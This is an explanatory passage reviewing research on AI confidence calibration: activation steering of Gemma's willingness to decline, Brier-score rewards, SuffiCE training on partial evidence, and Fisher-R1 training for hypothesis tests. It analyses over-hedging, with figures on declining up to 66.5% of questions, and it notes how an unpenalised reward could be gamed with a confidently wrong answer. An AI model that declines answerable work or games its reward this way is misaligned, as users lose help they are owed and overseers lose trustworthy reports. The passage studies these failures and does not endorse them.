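1. They recorded the model's internal activity on 25 questions it answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it answered correctly with low confidence.
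2. They subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence average, which gave a pattern associated with confidence.
3. They added or subtracted that pattern while the model worked on 500 new questions.

Lowering Gemma's confidence as far as possible made it decline 66.5% of the questions, while raising its confidence as far as possible reduced that to 7.0%. About two-thirds of the effect came from shifting confidence from the "decline" option to the real answers. Another quarter came from a change in how readily Gemma declined at a given level of confidence.

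Raising the confidence setting made Gemma answer more questions but did not improve its judgement. Of every 100 questions, it answered about 34 at the lowest setting and 93 at the highest, while its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59% to 54%. About half of the 59 or so extra answers were therefore wrong. If a wrong verdict does more harm than a correct one does good, those extra answers would have made matters worse.

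A model may hedge too much because it underestimates how likely its answers are to be right, or because its confidence threshold for giving them is too high. Telling it to be bolder mainly addresses the second problem. If the model underrates strong evidence, bolder instructions will produce more wrong verdicts along with more right ones. To find out which problem an assistant has, the person commissioning the research can give it questions with known answers and ask for a probability with each verdict. If the claims it rates "70% likely" are true 90% of the time, its confidence is too low. If its probabilities are accurate but it still answers "undetermined" at 90%, its threshold is too high for most purposes.

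In these experiments, the models' self-reported probabilities were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones than the probabilities the models assigned to the answer options, but the self-reports still helped predict when a model would decline to answer. All the models are old by late-2026 standards, and the researchers steered only Gemma. The experiments also used multiple-choice trivia, which is much simpler than a set of conflicting trials.

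### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues train a model to give both an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. A right answer earns one point and a wrong one earns nothing, and the model then loses points according to the Brier score:

reward = *r* − (*q* − *r*)²

Here *r* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true probability of being right is *p*, the average reward is

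*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so exaggerating or understating its confidence lowers the model's average score. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the model scores 0.49 on average by stating 70%, 0.40 by stating 100% and 0.45 by stating 50%. The *p*² term rewards the model for choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, it could get a perfect score by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating 0% confidence.

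Damani and colleagues report much better calibration with no loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question not in the training. But a model could state an accurate confidence of 70% and still write "proves" or "may possibly" in the next sentence. The reward also requires a known answer, which many open scientific questions lack.

### Training on incomplete evidence

An assistant's confidence should also change when its evidence changes. Li and colleagues trained models for this with a method they call SuffiCE:

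1. Take a question with a known answer and several pieces of evidence, and make versions that each include only some of the evidence.
2. Have the model answer each version ten times and record how often it is right.
3. Show the model a version and ask whether it has enough information to answer or should look for more. Treat the probability it gives to "answer" as its confidence.
4. Train that probability to match the success rate from step 2.

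One question described a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen. He had Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. The X-ray showed a blockage, but only the biopsy could confirm the cause. The table shows the results for Qwen3.5-9B.

| Evidence shown | Right answers, of 10 | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96% | 50% |
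| History and X-ray | 4 | 99% | 51% |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100% | 97% |

The untrained model was almost certain whatever evidence it was given. After training, its confidence rose sharply only when the decisive test was included. With the history alone, its confidence was 50%, which was still far too high.

A similar pattern appeared in questions that required facts from three paragraphs, each building on the one before. With only the first two paragraphs, the model succeeded 6% of the time, but its confidence was 71% before training and 16% after. Before training, its confidence had grown with the amount of relevant text, much as an assistant might become surer after reading five papers that don't address the question.

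Across four models and three datasets, SuffiCE reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60%. The researchers got much of that gain without the training, by rescaling the original models' confidence to fit the success rates. SuffiCE's scores were only 5% to 28% better than the rescaled ones. But SuffiCE also changed which questions the models were most confident about, which rescaling can't do. When models answered only the half of the medical exam questions they were most confident about, accuracy was 74% with SuffiCE and 65% without it.

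That comparison holds the number of answers constant, so the gain didn't come from declining more often. Training the confidence estimate also left the answering model unchanged. Any loss of helpfulness depends on the confidence someone requires before letting the model answer. The most demanding part of training is getting ten graded answers for every version of every question.

The confidence estimate can also come from another model. Measured by Brier score, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates predicted Kimi's success at least as accurately as Kimi's own trained estimate did. A developer could therefore add a separate check to an assistant without retraining it.

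Every question in these datasets has a right answer that more evidence would reveal. The method therefore teaches a model when to keep searching, which would help an assistant that stops after two small trials. It does not teach a model to recognise when the search is complete and the trials still don't settle a claim.

### Training for valid hypothesis tests

An assistant that chooses the wrong statistical test can draw conclusions that are too confident or too cautious. In *Fisher-R1*, Miao, Mu and colleagues (2026) trained open models to choose and run these tests. They used 8,642 simulated tasks with no effect, a borderline effect or a medium one, and added problems such as missing values and extreme observations. They first trained the models to imitate 3,851 analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used reinforcement learning.

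The reward depends mostly on how close the reported *p*-value is to that of a reference analysis. The researchers convert each *p*-value to a *z*-score, on which *p* = 0.05 is about 1.96 and smaller *p*-values are higher, with a maximum of 5. For a complete, readable answer,

reward = 0.9 × e^(−|*z* reported − *z* reference|) + 0.1 if the verdict is right.

Suppose the reference *p*-value is 0.04, which is significant at the 5% level.

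| Reported *p*-value | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | Right | 1.00 |
| 0.06 | Wrong | 0.76 |
| 0.0001 | Right | 0.24 |

A model that narrowly misses significance scores three times as high as one that reaches the right conclusion but greatly exaggerates the evidence. Understating the evidence lowers the score as much as exaggerating it. For example, if the reference p-value is 0.0001, reporting 0.04 scores 0.24.

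The researchers tested the models on P-Bench, a set of 425 tasks based on real data from economics, biology and medicine. In the table, "close *p*-value" means the verdict was right and the *z*-score was within 0.5 of the reference.

| Model | Easy tasks: right verdict | Easy: close *p*-value | Hard tasks: right verdict | Hard: close *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before training | 78.5% | 41.4% | 51.5% | 23.7% |
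| Fisher-R1-14B, after training | 87.4% | 64.2% | 65.8% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.9% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70.9% | 54.2% | 46.8% | 26.3% |

Training clearly improved the small model, but it beat GPT-5.4 only slightly on the stricter measure, and GPT-5.4 reached more correct verdicts on the easy tasks. The comparison doesn't include the strongest models of late 2026. Even after training, the small model got close to the reference *p*-value on only a third of the hard tasks.

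In one example of how training can prevent an overclaim, GPT-5.4 and Fisher-R1 tested whether the number of mutations in a tumour is related to the share of cancer cells in the sample. A few extreme values created an apparent link. GPT-5.4 identified them but still used an ordinary linear regression and reported a significant result. Fisher-R1 used a test based on ranks, which extreme values affect much less, and found no significant link.

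Most of the improvement probably came from simpler skills. When the smaller 7-billion-parameter version was compared, operational failures fell from 185 to 36 of 425 runs, while errors in choosing a method fell only from 50 to 29. On tasks with deliberately flawed data, the trained model met the stricter standard 23% of the time, up from 12%.

The main results don't separate false positives from missed effects, so they can't show whether training made the model more cautious or more accurate. A model that reports fewer false findings might also detect fewer real ones, as Liu's agents did when told to use a stricter standard.

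P-Bench also accepts only two verdicts, significant or not significant at the 5% level. "Not significant" covers both a result that rules out any important effect and one from a trial too small to settle the question. A model could therefore do well on P-Bench and still confuse "contradicted" with "undetermined". Simulated tasks could correct this, because whoever creates the data knows the true effect. Developers could require a confidence interval, compare it with a margin set in advance, and reduce the reward equally for calling a clear result undetermined and for calling an unclear one settled.
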